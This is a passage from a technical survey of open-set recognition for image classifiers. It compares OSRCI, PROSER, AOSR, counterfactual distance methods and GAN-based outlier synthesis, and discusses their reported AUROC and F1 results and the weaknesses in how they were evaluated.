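Applying the same objective to pixels instead of codes would be an adversarial attack, which alters an image by amounts too small for people to notice until the classifier changes its answer. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and tiny changes to many of them can add up to a large change in the logits. An altered picture of a cat would still look like a cat, so training on it as an example of class K+1 would teach the classifier to reject slightly noisy pictures of cats.

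In OSRCI, every candidate is an output of the generator, so the search can change stroke shapes or colours in ways the generator has learned, but it cannot adjust single pixels at will. Neal and colleagues argue that this confines the search to realistic images, including plausible ones that belong to no real class. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the search still follows the classifier's gradient and the generator may produce ordinary cats that the classifier fails to recognise.

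### Results on the standard tests

To score an input, OSRCI subtracts the largest known-class probability from the probability of the extra class:

$$P^*=p_{K+1}-\max_{i\le K}p_i$$

With the extra logit fixed at 0, this score is positive exactly when every known logit is negative. It is −0.90 for the logits (4, 1, 0) and 0.61 for (−2, −2, −2). The subtraction can separate two inputs that have the same probability of being unknown. Suppose that probability is 20%, and the classifier assigns the remaining 80% to "cat" for one input but splits it evenly among three classes for the other. Their scores are −0.60 and −0.07, so the ambiguous input ranks as more unknown. This brings back some of the confusion between uncertain and unknown that the extra class was supposed to avoid. Neal and colleagues added the subtraction to better separate known from unknown inputs, but they don't report results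 without it.

The next table lists their AUROC figures, averaged over five splits into known and unknown classes. They give standard deviations only for the first three tests.

| Test | Softmax threshold | OpenMax | G-OpenMax variant | OSRCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | .978 ± .006 | .981 ± .005 | .984 ± .005 | .988 ± .004 |
| SVHN | .886 ± .014 | .894 ± .013 | .896 ± .017 | .910 ± .010 |
| CIFAR-10 | .677 ± .038 | .695 ± .044 | .675 ± .044 | .699 ± .038 |
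| CIFAR+10 | .816 | .817 | .827 | .838 |
| CIFAR+50 | .805 | .796 | .819 | .827 |
| TinyImageNet | .577 | .576 | .580 | .586 |

OSRCI ranks first on all six tests, but mostly by a small margin. Compared with the softmax threshold, it nearly halves the share of wrongly ordered pairs (1 − AUROC) on MNIST, from 2.2% to 1.2%. The share falls from 11.4% to 9.0% on SVHN, from 32.3% to 30.1% on CIFAR-10, and from 42.3% to 41.4% on TinyImageNet, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

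With five splits, some of these differences could be due to chance. If the splits for each method were independent, the gains on MNIST and SVHN would each be about three times their standard error, and the gain on CIFAR-10 would be slightly less than its standard error. Most of the spread on CIFAR-10 probably comes from some splits being harder than others. If all methods used the same five splits, one method could be consistently better despite the large standard deviations, but Neal and colleagues do not report the differences for each split. Oza and Patel reprint the averages with smaller standard deviations, such as 0.032 for the softmax threshold on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 on SVHN, which would not change the conclusion for either dataset.

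The comparison with OpenMax is even closer on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.699 against OpenMax's 0.695. OpenMax's score there is somewhat favorable, because Neal and colleagues searched for the tail size that gave it the best AUROC.

Training on the generated images did not harm accuracy on the known classes:

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold and OpenMax | .995 ± .002 | .947 ± .006 | .801 ± .032 |
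| G-OpenMax variant | .996 ± .001 | .948 ± .008 | .816 ± .035 |
| OSRCI | .996 ± .001 | .951 ± .006 | .821 ± .029 |

The rise of two percentage points on CIFAR-10 is about as large as the gain in AUROC. Some of both gains could come from extra training, because $C_{K+1}$ starts from the finished weights of $C_K$ and trains further. Neal and colleagues report no control that trains equally long without generated images. The baseline clearly had room to improve, since Vaze and colleagues later got 0.872 on CIFAR-10 from OSRCI itself by using a better training recipe.

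Neal and colleagues also used 6,400 generated images in every test and did not examine the effect of this number. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per known class, so class K+1 is only somewhat larger than the others. TinyImageNet has 500 per class, so the extra class is almost 13 times as large as any known one.

### The scores labelled "G-OpenMax"

The G-OpenMax column does not show the method that Ge and colleagues published. Neal and colleagues considered its conditional GAN outdated and built a variant around their own encoder and generator, which they marked with an asterisk. The variant picks two random training images, encodes both, and decodes a random point on the line between the codes:

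$$x_{\text{int}}=G\big(\theta E(x_1)+(1-\theta)E(x_2)\big),\qquad \theta\sim U(0,1)$$

The variant keeps an image if the classifier's highest probability is below 0.5, collects 6,400 such images, and applies OpenMax's Weibull step to the retrained classifier. The original mixes the codes of all known classes and can extrapolate beyond them, but leaves the noise vector unchanged. The variant only interpolates, and it blends all features of two images, including position and colour.

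The substitution was sensible for a comparison because OSRCI and its rival then used the same generator. OSRCI's lead of 0.024 on CIFAR-10 and 0.014 on SVHN is therefore some evidence that searching works better than blending, although the two methods also compute their final scores differently. The curves behind the averages show that the variant did reasonably well when allowed few false alarms but fell below the methods without generated images when allowed many.

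Later papers soon dropped the asterisk. Oza and Patel copied the six scores and listed them under "G-OpenMax" with the original paper's conference and year, though they stated that the numbers came from Neal and colleagues. *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition* (2020) and Vaze and colleagues also list the same six numbers as G-OpenMax. Ge and colleagues tested the original G-OpenMax on digits, handwritten symbols and ImageNet but never on CIFAR-10, so the often-copied CIFAR-10 score of 0.675 is not a result for their method.

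### Counterfactuals at test time

Counterfactual images can also be used to examine a test image instead of to train the classifier. *C2AE* takes a similar approach. Its decoder takes an image's features and a class label, and learns to reconstruct the image well if the label is right and badly if it is wrong. At test time, Oza and Patel try every known class and reject the image if even the best reconstruction is poor. With networks similar to those of Neal and colleagues and no generated training samples, they report an AUROC of 0.895 on CIFAR-10 and 0.748 on TinyImageNet.

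Yue, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Zero-Shot and Open-Set Visual Recognition*, made the counterfactual explicit. They assume that two things determine an image: its class, and a set of "sample attributes" z that covers everything else, such as the slant of a digit or the colour of its background. For each test image x, their method infers z(x) and then generates one image per known class, keeping z(x) fixed and changing only the class. It flags x as unknown if the nearest of these images is too far away:

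$$d_{\min}(x)=\min_{k\le K}\lVert x-G(z(x),k)\rVert_2>\tau$$

In one split, the known digits are 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8. A test image of a 4 yields a version of each known digit in the same handwriting, and the generated 4 should closely match the original. A test image of a 0 also yields a version of each known digit, but none of them should look like a 0.

Yue and colleagues ask what an image of uncertain origin would look like if it belonged to each known class in turn. This is nearly the reverse of the question in OSRCI, where Neal and colleagues ask what a known image would look like if it belonged to no known class. Yue and colleagues also follow a different theory, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's, in which one infers the background facts, changes a single variable and works out the consequences. Their method trains no extra class, and an ordinary classifier labels any image that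 passes the distance test.

The method works only if z carries no information about the class. If z(x) encoded the shape of a 0, the decoder could ignore the class label and return a 0 all six times, and the method would classify the image as known. Yue and colleagues counter this with two losses. The first keeps the distribution of z close to a fixed Gaussian, which limits how much class information z can hold. The second pulls the version with the correct class towards the original and pushes the other versions away. Sun and Dong describe a GAN loss as a third component, but Yue and colleagues set its weight to 0 in their open-set experiments.

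Yue and colleagues measured macro-F1 over the known classes and "unknown". On MNIST they scored 91.4, compared with 85.9 for OpenMax and 76.8 for a softmax threshold. The differences were much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the scores were 72.6, 71.4 and 70.4 in the same order. They were larger on CIFAR+50, which has 50 unknown classes, at 74.6, 67.7 and 66.0. These figures cannot be compared with the AUROC scores of OSRCI, a method Yue and colleagues left out of their comparison. The figures also depend on a threshold, which they set between 0.5 and 0.9 depending on the dataset, without explaining how they chose it. They acknowledge that the images generated for CIFAR-10 make no visual sense, although the distances still help to separate known from unknown.

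Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, interpret distance in the opposite way. They look for the smallest change that would move an input into each of the other known classes, and treat a small average distance as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. They measure the change in the classifier's feature space, where they expect unfamiliar inputs to lie close to the boundaries between classes. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, and house numbers, textures and scenes as the unfamiliar data, their average AUROC was 0.971, compared with 0.793 for the maximum softmax score. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the better of their two versions scored 0.935 against 0.907, but did worse than the softmax score on one of the four unfamiliar datasets. So unfamiliar inputs often lie near class boundaries, as OSRCI also assumes, but not always.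 The unfamiliar test data came from other datasets, and held-out classes may behave differently.

### When the classifier defines "unknown"

OSRCI's search ends at an image to which $C_K$ assigns low logits for every known class. But $C_K$ is the same network whose outputs on unknown inputs needed correcting. Suppose it was trained on cats, dogs and horses, and gives trucks a high logit for "cat". A search that starts from a cat moves away from everything with a high "cat" logit, trucks included, so it is unlikely to produce anything like a truck. If $C_K$ instead gives trucks low logits for all three classes, a threshold on the maximum logit would already reject them. The generated images can therefore help with the worst mistakes only indirectly, if training on them lowers the logits far from the known classes as well as at their edge.

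The reference point of 0 is a further difficulty, because how far the search can go depends on the overall level of the logits, which the training of $C_K$ doesn't set. Ordinary training fixes only the gaps between logits, so a network that gives an image (14, 11, 10) fits the training data exactly as well as one that gives it (4, 1, 0). Under the search objective, the probability of "unknown" is below one in a million for the first network and 1.7% for the second. If a network's three logits always averaged 0, no image could have a probability of "unknown" above 25%.

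*Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (Sricharan and Srivastava, 2018) compared a new GAN with an earlier one, both used to produce samples for uniform-target training. The earlier GAN generates images that are near the training data and that the classifier is unsure about. The new one instead generates images that are away from the training data but that the classifier is confident about, which are the classifier's mistakes. With handwritten characters as the known data, the earlier GAN drew complete characters, while the new one drew well-defined fragments of characters. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and three other image collections as the unknown, the new GAN improved AUROC by about 12% on average over the earlier one.

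That large difference suggests that low confidence is a poor guide to where a classifier needs correcting, but the comparison doesn't test OSRCI directly. Both GANs learn to produce samples from random codes, whereas OSRCI starts each search from a real image. The unknown images also came from other datasets, where confident mistakes far from the training data matter more than they do when the unknowns are new kinds of animal.

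Starting from real images protects OSRCI from a failure of the earlier kind of GAN, whose samples can lack variety. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) trained such a GAN on two-dimensional data, where the samples are easy to plot, and found that they clustered along only part of the boundary. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) likewise found that the samples varied too little to improve detection. OSRCI draws its starting images at random from the training set, so its searches at least start from every known class.

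OSRCI offers less protection against unknown classes with entirely new features. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) observe that existing open-set methods detect novelty by the absence of familiar features. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that such detectors consistently miss anomalies whose novelty the network's features do not capture. OSRCI's objective encourages the same reliance on absence, because the quickest way to lower the logit for "cat" is to remove whatever makes the image look like a cat. A generator trained on cats, dogs and horses also hasn't learned to add new features such as wheels. An unknown object that looks much like a cat but has one unfamiliar part could therefore keep a high "cat" logit.

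Using the classifier to locate the boundary can still produce useful samples. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) moves the features of training images in small steps until the classifier's prediction switches, continues for a few more steps, and then turns the altered features into images with a diffusion model. Neal and colleagues had left open which images to start from, and *BOOD* uses only those closest to the boundary, measured by the number of steps needed to switch the prediction. Its stopping rule is even cruder than OSRCI's, because a feature that has just crossed into another known class may belong to that class. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and five other datasets as the unfamiliar data, its average AUROC was nevertheless 0.974, compared with 0.902 for an earlier diffusion method that samples from sparse regions of the feature space without locating the boundary. With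 100 ImageNet classes as the known data, the scores were 0.924 and 0.920.

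## Mixing features inside the classifier: PROSER and AOSR

G-OpenMax and OSRCI train a GAN to produce images for class K+1. PROSER and AOSR instead create unknown samples as feature vectors inside the classifier, so they don't require a generator. PROSER mixes the features of two known images, while AOSR draws random points from the feature space.

### How PROSER makes an unknown sample

Zhou, Ye and Zhan (2021), in *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition*, start with a trained K-class classifier and give it an extra output for "unknown". They then split the network at a middle layer. The layers before the split, $\phi_{pre}$, turn two images of different classes into hidden features, which PROSER averages with a random weight λ:

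$$\tilde h=\lambda\,\phi_{pre}(x_i)+(1-\lambda)\,\phi_{pre}(x_j),\qquad y_i\neq y_j$$

The mixture passes through the remaining layers, and the network learns to assign the result to class K+1:

$$\ell_2=\sum_{(i,j)}-\log p_{K+1}(\tilde h)$$

This kind of mixing is called manifold mixup. Verma and colleagues introduced it in 2019 to make ordinary classifiers smoother, and gave each mixture a blend of the two original labels. Zhou and colleagues label each mixture "unknown" instead.

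Suppose the middle layer gives a cat the features (4, 0, 2) and a dog the features (0, 4, 2). With λ = 0.6, the mixture is (2.4, 1.6, 2). The remaining layers might turn it into logits of 3 for "cat", 2 for "dog", −1 for "horse" and 1 for "unknown". The probability of "unknown" is then 8.9%, and the loss is 2.42. Training raises the "unknown" logit and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities, so it mostly lowers "cat" (66%) and "dog" (24%) and barely changes "horse". Mixtures therefore tighten the boundary between the two classes they come from.

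The weight λ comes from a Beta(2, 2) distribution, which makes even mixtures more likely. About 69% of mixtures take at least a quarter from each image. Zhou and colleagues reason that a point close to one class should not count as a new class, while the region midway between two classes is often one of low confidence.

### An output that comes second

The output for "unknown" also learns from the known images. Zhou and colleagues call it a dummy classifier and train it to have the second-highest logit on every known image, just behind the correct class:

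$$\ell_1=\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[-\log p_y(x)-\beta\log p^{\setminus y}_{K+1}(x)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss over all K+1 outputs. In the second, $p^{\setminus y}$ denotes the probabilities with the correct class removed. For example, a cat sample might have logits of 6 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "horse". If the dummy logit is 0, the dummy's probability among the three remaining outputs is 9%, and the second term is 2.41. If the dummy logit is 3, that probability is 67% and the second term falls to 0.41, while "cat" still has 93% of the full probability. Raising the dummy logit much further would increase the first term more than it reduces the second.

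The dummy logit is meant to act as a threshold that adapts to each image. It is trained to exceed the logit of every class except the correct one. If trucks are an unknown class, no known class is correct for an image of a truck, so the dummy logit should be the highest. This works if the truck's logits for the known classes resemble those that wrong classes usually get. If the network gives the truck as high a "cat" logit as it gives real cats, the dummy logit will probably come second, as it does for a cat, and only the mixtures could correct the mistake.

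PROSER minimises $\ell_1+\gamma\ell_2$, with β = 1 and γ = 0.1. It computes $\ell_1$ on one half of each training batch and $\ell_2$ on the other. For $\ell_2$, it shuffles the images to form pairs and skips any pair in which both images belong to the same class.

A single dummy output would have to recognise all unknown classes, though they may have little in common. Zhou and colleagues therefore use five and take the highest of their logits as the logit of class K+1, so each unknown image needs to match only one of them. In a test with 15 known and 15 unknown classes from CIFAR-100, adding dummy outputs helped at first, but performance declined beyond 11. *Towards Effective Open-set Graph Class-incremental Learning* (2025), which classifies the nodes of graphs, gives the unknown samples no class of their own. These samples are mixtures of many different pairs and do not form a meaningful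 cluster, so the loss pushes them away from the centres of all known classes.

After training, the dummy logits may still be too low compared with the known ones. PROSER therefore adds a constant bias to the dummy logits, chosen so that the classifier accepts 95% of the known images in a validation set. For example, if 95% of these images have a known logit at least 1.2 above the highest dummy logit, the bias can be just under 1.2. This method needs no unknown images, but the classifier will reject about one known image in 20. The bias has no effect on AUROC if the "unknown" score is the gap between the dummy and known logits, because it shifts every score equally.

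### Can a mixture land on a third class?

Zhou and colleagues argue against mixing pixels in PROSER, although it would be even simpler, because a blend of two images may resemble a third known class. The network would then learn to reject genuine members of that class. Pixel blends also stay the same throughout training, whereas mixed features improve as training changes the layers that produce them.

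Their CIFAR-100 test supports the choice. The table gives macro-F1, in percent, for four settings of the Beta distribution, where a higher α means more even mixtures.

| | α = 0.4 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing pixels | 62.3 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 64.1 |
| Mixing hidden features | 63.0 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 70.7 |

Zhou and colleagues used results from this test to guide their settings for all other datasets, even though the test included real unknown classes, which should not inform settings in a strict evaluation.

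In feature space, too, a mixture of two classes can be classified as a third known class. Suppose a network mixes features just before its final linear layer, where mixing features gives the same result as mixing logits. A cat image has logits of 5 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and −5 for "horse", and a horse image has −5, 4 and 5. The even mixture has logits of 0, 4 and 0, so the network classifies it as a dog.

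The dummy output offers some protection. If there is one dummy output and it has the second-highest logit on both images, that logit is between 4 and 5 each time, so its average is also above 4 and the mixture already counts as "unknown". But this argument fails when nonlinear layers follow the mixing, as they do in PROSER.

*OpenAUC* also trains on mixed hidden features, but gives them a small weight in the loss because they may fall near another known class. Weights of 0.1 and 0.2 worked best, and performance tended to fall as the weight increased, possibly because some mixed features did fall near another known class.

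Even a mixture that avoids all other classes may be ambiguous between its two source classes, and Boult and colleagues' objection that "uncertain is not unknown" applies to it. *Enhancing Multi-view Open-set Learning via Ambiguity Uncertainty Calibration and View-wise Debiasing* (2025) addresses this by keeping part of the label's weight on the two source classes and dividing the rest equally between "one of these two" and "unknown". This label seems to describe a point halfway between a cat and a dog more accurately than PROSER's does.

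### PROSER's results

The next table gives the AUROC that Zhou and colleagues report on the standard tests. GFROSR, a 2020 method by Perera and colleagues, gives the classifier a reconstruction of each image along with the original.

| Test | Softmax threshold | OSRCI | GFROSR | PROSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | .886 | .910 | .935 | .943 |
| CIFAR-10 | .677 | .699 | .831 | .891 |
| CIFAR+10 | .816 | .838 | .915 | .960 |
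| CIFAR+50 | .805 | .827 | .913 | .953 |
| TinyImageNet | .577 | .586 | .647 | .693 |

Closed-set accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.5% to 96.4% on SVHN, from 92.8% to 92.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.2% to 52.1% on TinyImageNet.

However, the gain of 0.214 over the softmax threshold on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence for PROSER. Zhou and colleagues copied the scores for softmax, OpenMax, G-OpenMax and OSRCI, which come from Neal and colleagues' 2018 experiments. The ordinary classifier in those experiments was 80.1% accurate on the known classes of CIFAR-10, while the one PROSER starts from was 92.8% accurate. Zhou and colleagues say they use the same architecture as Neal and colleagues, but a difference of almost 13 percentage points suggests a larger network, longer training or both. They do not report the AUROC of their own ordinary classifier, so readers cannot tell from the table how much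 of the gain comes from mixing and dummy outputs.

Zhou and colleagues list C2AE's scores as 0.711 on CIFAR-10 and 0.581 on TinyImageNet, but Oza and Patel originally reported 0.895 and 0.748. By those figures, C2AE would beat PROSER on both tests.

The ablation is better evidence because it compares variants with Zhou and colleagues' own plain classifier. It used 15 known classes from CIFAR-100 and between 15 and 85 unknown ones. Mixed features and dummy outputs each improved macro-F1 over a softmax threshold, and combining them worked best at every level of openness.

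*OpenAUC* compares a well-trained ordinary classifier with one trained with mixed features, using the paper's own metric. Mixing raised the score from 88.1 to 89.2 on CIFAR-10 and from 74.3 to 75.9 on TinyImageNet, but both gains were smaller than the spread between splits. The improvement was clearer on CIFAR+50, where the score rose from 90.2 to 93.6.

### PROSER on ImageNet

In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) tested PROSER on full-size ImageNet photographs. They had to rewrite the program to use a larger network, and found that the original code did not check whether the two images in a pair came from different classes, although the published method requires it. With six equally common known classes, about one random pair in six comes from a single class. An average of two cats is probably still recognisable as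 a cat, so training on it as "unknown" would hinder the classifier.

The three tests increase in difficulty. In the easiest, the known classes are dog breeds and the unknown classes are things like vehicles and food. In the middle test, the unknown classes are other four-legged animals. In the hardest, the known and unknown classes come from the same broad categories. The table gives AUROC for networks that saw no real outliers during training.

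| Test | Maximum softmax score | Maximum logit score | PROSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | .881 | .969 | .880 |
| Middle | .773 | .852 | .798 |
| Hardest | .801 | .836 | .795 |

PROSER did worse than the maximum logit score on all three tests, although that score needs no extra training. Because AUROC doesn't count labelling errors, Bisgin and colleagues prefer to measure the share of known images that the classifier accepts and labels correctly when it lets through a given share of unknown ones. With 10% of unknown images let through, PROSER reached 58.5%, 47.4% and 51.8% on the three tests, from easiest to hardest, while the maximum logit score reached 65.6%, 50.1% and 51.9%. On the hardest test, the plain softmax score did better than both, at 54.0%.

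PROSER did better on networks first trained with uniform targets on real outliers. It then scored 68.7% on the easiest test and 50.2% on the middle one at the same 10% rate, the best results of any method. Bisgin and colleagues suggest that training on real outliers had already gathered unknown images in the centre of the feature space, where mixtures could refine the boundary. The combination is useful when real outliers are available, but mixing was supposed to make them unnecessary.

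The number of dummy outputs was also hard to set. For networks trained without outliers, the best numbers were 100, 1 and 10 on the three tests, respectively. Bisgin and colleagues used real outliers to find these values and saw no pattern that would predict them.

### AOSR: random points in feature space

Mixtures lie between known classes, but an unknown class could lie anywhere. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, developed a method called AOSR (auxiliary open-set risk) that covers the whole space instead:

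1. Train an ordinary classifier and take the output of its second-to-last layer as the feature vector of each image.
2. Draw random points uniformly from this feature space, three for every training image.
3. Estimate how much each point resembles the known data, and give it a weight in the loss accordingly.
4. Train a new K+1 classifier on the real features and the weighted random points, with the points as class K+1.

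AOSR needs step 3 because some random points land among the known classes. It scores the points with an isolation forest, which repeatedly divides the data at random and counts how many divisions it takes to isolate each point. Points in sparse regions need few divisions. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that a point more closely resembles known data. By default, AOSR picks a threshold τ that marks 10% of the points as unknown. Points that score above 2τ get a weight of zero, and the weight declines gradually between τ and 2τ.

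The total weight of class K+1 changes during training and is roughly $n\beta/n'$, where $n$ is the number of training images, $n'$ is the number the classifier currently rejects, and $\beta$ is a setting unrelated to PROSER's $\beta$. With 1,000 images, 10 rejections and $\beta = 0.05$, the weight is about 5. If rejections rise to 100, it drops to 0.5, so the random points cannot easily outweigh the known classes.

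PROSER and AOSR share seven tests in which the unknown inputs come from other sources. The table gives macro-F1 in percent, averaged over the ten known classes and the "unknown" class.

| Known classes | Unknown inputs | PROSER | AOSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs, cropped | 84.9 | 79.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs, resized | 82.4 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes, cropped | 86.7 | 83.9 |
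| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes, resized | 85.6 | 83.8 |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 86.2 | 82.5 |
| MNIST | Digits with added noise | 87.4 | 95.3 |
| MNIST | Pure noise | 88.2 | 95.3 |

PROSER was better at rejecting real photographs and letters, and AOSR was better at rejecting noise. This would be expected if mixtures resemble inputs that are similar to the known classes, and random points resemble inputs unlike any known class. The two papers may have used different networks, though, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

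AOSR's settings involve the same trade-off. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.16 improved its score on letters but reduced it on both kinds of noise, so the best value depends on which unknown inputs will appear. On the standard split of CIFAR-10, with six known classes, AOSR had a macro-F1 of 0.705, compared with 0.600 for a softmax threshold and 0.700 for GFROSR. Fang and colleagues copied these baseline scores from earlier work too.

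### What the error bound promises

AOSR's main contribution is theoretical. Fang and colleagues wanted to know whether a classifier can provably learn to reject unknown classes from known data alone. They measure its error as a weighted sum,

$$R^\alpha(h)=(1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{known}}(h)+\alpha\,R_{\text{unknown}}(h),$$

where α is the importance of the unknown classes. Their theorem compares the classifier $\hat h$ that their procedure selects with the best one available. If there are at least as many random points as training images, n, the bound has this form:

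$$\Big|R^\alpha(\hat h)-\min_h R^\alpha(h)\Big|\;\le\;A_\tau\,O_p\big(n^{-(1-\delta)/2}\big)+B\;U(0<r\le 2\tau)$$

The constant δ can be any small positive number, so the first term shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, the usual rate for ordinary classification. Quadrupling the number of training images roughly halves it. In the second term, r is the density of known data relative to the random points, and U is the share of random points for which r is positive but at most 2τ. These points lie at the sparse edges of the known classes, where AOSR may mistake known data for unknown. A smaller τ reduces this term but increases $A_\tau$, so τ can safely shrink only as the training set grows.

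The proof that uniform random points can stand in for non-uniform unknown classes relies on the strong assumption that some available classifier separates known from unknown inputs perfectly, everywhere in the space. Such a classifier makes no mistakes on unknown inputs, whatever their distribution, so the best classifier for uniform unknown inputs is also a best classifier for the real ones. The real unknown classes must still fall where random points can land and may not overlap with the known classes. The available classifiers must also include ones that combine this perfect rejection with each possible way of labelling the known classes.

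Without the assumption of perfect separation, Fang and colleagues prove only a weaker bound, with two additional terms. One measures how differently the available classifiers behave on uniform and real unknown inputs. The other is the lowest combined error that any single classifier can achieve on both. Neither term shrinks with more training data. Fang and colleagues list the case without the assumption as an open problem.

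The assumption is plausible for images, since a truck is never also a cat, but it can fail for the features AOSR uses. Those features come from an ordinary classifier, which learned only what distinguishes the known classes from one another. If it maps a truck to the same features as a cat, no classifier trained on those features can tell them apart. The theorem therefore does not cover the kind of unknown input that is hard to detect.

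The number of dimensions is another practical difficulty. Dividing each of 20 feature axes in half creates about a million cells. For CIFAR-10, AOSR would draw 150,000 random points, three for each of the 50,000 training images, which would leave most of the cells empty.

Fang and colleagues checked the rate on two crescent-shaped clusters in the plane, with uniformly distributed points as the unknown class. As n rose from 100 to 15,000, the error stayed between $0.5/\sqrt n$ and $8/\sqrt n$, and accuracy approached 100%. This agrees with the theory, but the real and artificial unknowns had the same distribution, and the two bounds differ by a factor of 16.

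The proof also applies only to weights estimated with a kernel method, which is too slow for large datasets, so the isolation forest version of AOSR has no guarantee. That version performed better on the MNIST tests, with an average macro-F1 of 0.910, compared with 0.855 for the kernel method.

### Swapping features between sensors

Recent methods change features in other ways. *SASep* (2025), which classifies three-dimensional objects, combines the parts that matter least for recognising each object, so the mixtures keep less of the known classes' structure. *DINO Eats CLIP* (2026) uses a model that places images and text in a shared space. It shifts a known class's features in the direction from the text features of that class's name to those of an unseen class's name. This can produce features that aren't blends of known classes, but someone has to supply the unseen classes' names.

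Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation*, combine features from two sources, such as a camera and a laser scanner. When they plotted the mixtures produced by ordinary mixup, some fell among the known data. They instead use Feature Mixing, which picks N features at random from each source and swaps them. If the camera features are (1, 2, 3, 4) and the laser features are (9, 8, 7, 6), swapping one feature from each could produce (1, 6, 3, 4) and (9, 8, 7, 2). The classifier then learns to maximise the entropy of its probabilities on the mixed features, as in Jo and colleagues' method.

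A swap changes 2N values, each by at most δ, the largest difference between any camera feature and any laser feature. The altered vector therefore lies within $\sqrt{2N}\,\delta$ of the original. Liu and colleagues also argue that the vector lies in a region where known data are rare, because the two sources have different average features. A larger N moves it further out.

They tested the method on street scenes in which every kind of vehicle was unknown. The vehicles appeared in the training scenes, but without labels. AUROC rose from 0.870 to 0.915, while ordinary mixup scored 0.868. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known points, the classifier accepted 38% of unknown points, down from 53%. The quality of its labels for known objects hardly changed.

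Feature Mixing's advantage over mixup was much smaller for recognising human actions from video and motion. With four other video collections as the unknown data, average AUROC was 0.926 without generated samples, 0.940 with mixup and 0.942 with Feature Mixing. On the kitchen videos, one of the four collections, every kind of generated sample lowered AUROC, and Feature Mixing lowered it from 0.977 to 0.963.

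Feature Mixing can also work with a single source. Liu and colleagues split the video features into two halves and swapped values between them, which raised AUROC from 0.831 to 0.844 and accuracy on known actions from 86.9% to 88.9%.

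## Generators trained against the classifier: ARPL+CS and DIAS

PROSER and AOSR don't use a generator. ARPL+CS and DIAS return to using a GAN, but also use the classifier to train its generator. The generator is trained to produce images that a discriminator can't tell apart from the training data. The classifier must also assign these images similar probabilities across the known classes. OSRCI searches for low-logit images one at a time using a classifier with frozen weights, whereas ARPL+CS and DIAS train the generator and classifier together, so the generated images change as the classifier improves.

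### Two demands on one generator

The idea goes back to Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*. They used uniform-target training and concluded from a small experiment that the samples should lie close to the known data. In the experiment, they drew two known classes as clusters in the plane and added 100 artificial outliers. When the outliers came from a square 100 units wide, the classifier remained overconfident in the area around the clusters. When they came from a square 40 units wide, it was confident only at the clusters and uncertain across the rest of the larger square. The smaller square has about a sixth of the area, so the 100 points covered it about six times as densely.

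To produce nearby samples for images, Lee and colleagues added a term to the usual GAN objective:

$$\min_G\max_D\;\beta\,\mathbb E_z\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal U\,\|\,p(G(z)))\big]+\mathbb E_x[\log D(x)]+\mathbb E_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The KL divergence measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from an even spread $\mathcal U$. With three classes, it is 1.98 for probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, and only 0.01 for 40%, 30% and 30%. The divergence differs from the uniform-target loss by a constant, so minimising one minimises the other.

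A perfect picture of a cat fools the discriminator but incurs a large KL penalty, because the classifier labels it with high confidence. Random noise may get a low-confidence prediction from the classifier, but the discriminator easily detects that it is generated. The best compromise should be an image at the low-density edge of the known data. Each training cycle updates the discriminator to detect generated images, then the generator using feedback from both networks, and then the classifier using labelled images and newly generated ones.

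The generator and the classifier both lower the KL term, so the two cooperate. A generator trained against the classifier would instead produce images that the classifier is wrongly confident about, as Sricharan and Srivastava's later GAN does.

Lee and colleagues' method made a 13-layer network much better at telling known images from unknown ones. With house numbers as the known data and photographs of scenes as the unknown, AUROC rose from 0.618 to 0.996. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, it rose from 0.407 to 0.751, while accuracy on the known classes went from 80.1% to 81.4%. But a baseline of 0.407 is worse than guessing, and an ordinary classifier with a smaller network scored 0.898 on the house numbers. Lee and colleagues also tuned their settings on 1,000 images from each unknown dataset and reported the best test result, so the method used unknown data as well as known data.

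A later comparison found a much smaller benefit. In *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021) tested a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. When the unknown images came from CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.863 with ordinary training and 0.878 with Lee and colleagues' method. With images of house numbers as the unknown data, the scores were 0.906 and 0.922.

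### What uniform targets change

A generator that aims close to the known data will sometimes hit it. Uniform targets are more forgiving of this than class K+1.

Suppose that real cats occur with density a at some point in image space, and generated images with density b, after weighting by their importance in the loss. The classifier that minimises the expected loss gives "cat" the probability

$$p_{\text{cat}}=\frac{a+b/K}{a+b}$$

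under uniform targets, and every other class gets $\frac{b/K}{a+b}$. With six known classes and b twice as large as a, "cat" gets 44% and each other class 11%. The classifier is less confident, but it still says "cat", as it would for any b. With class K+1, the same images would get 67% for "unknown" and 33% for "cat", so the classifier would reject real cats.

In exchange, the classifier can signal "unknown" only through low confidence.

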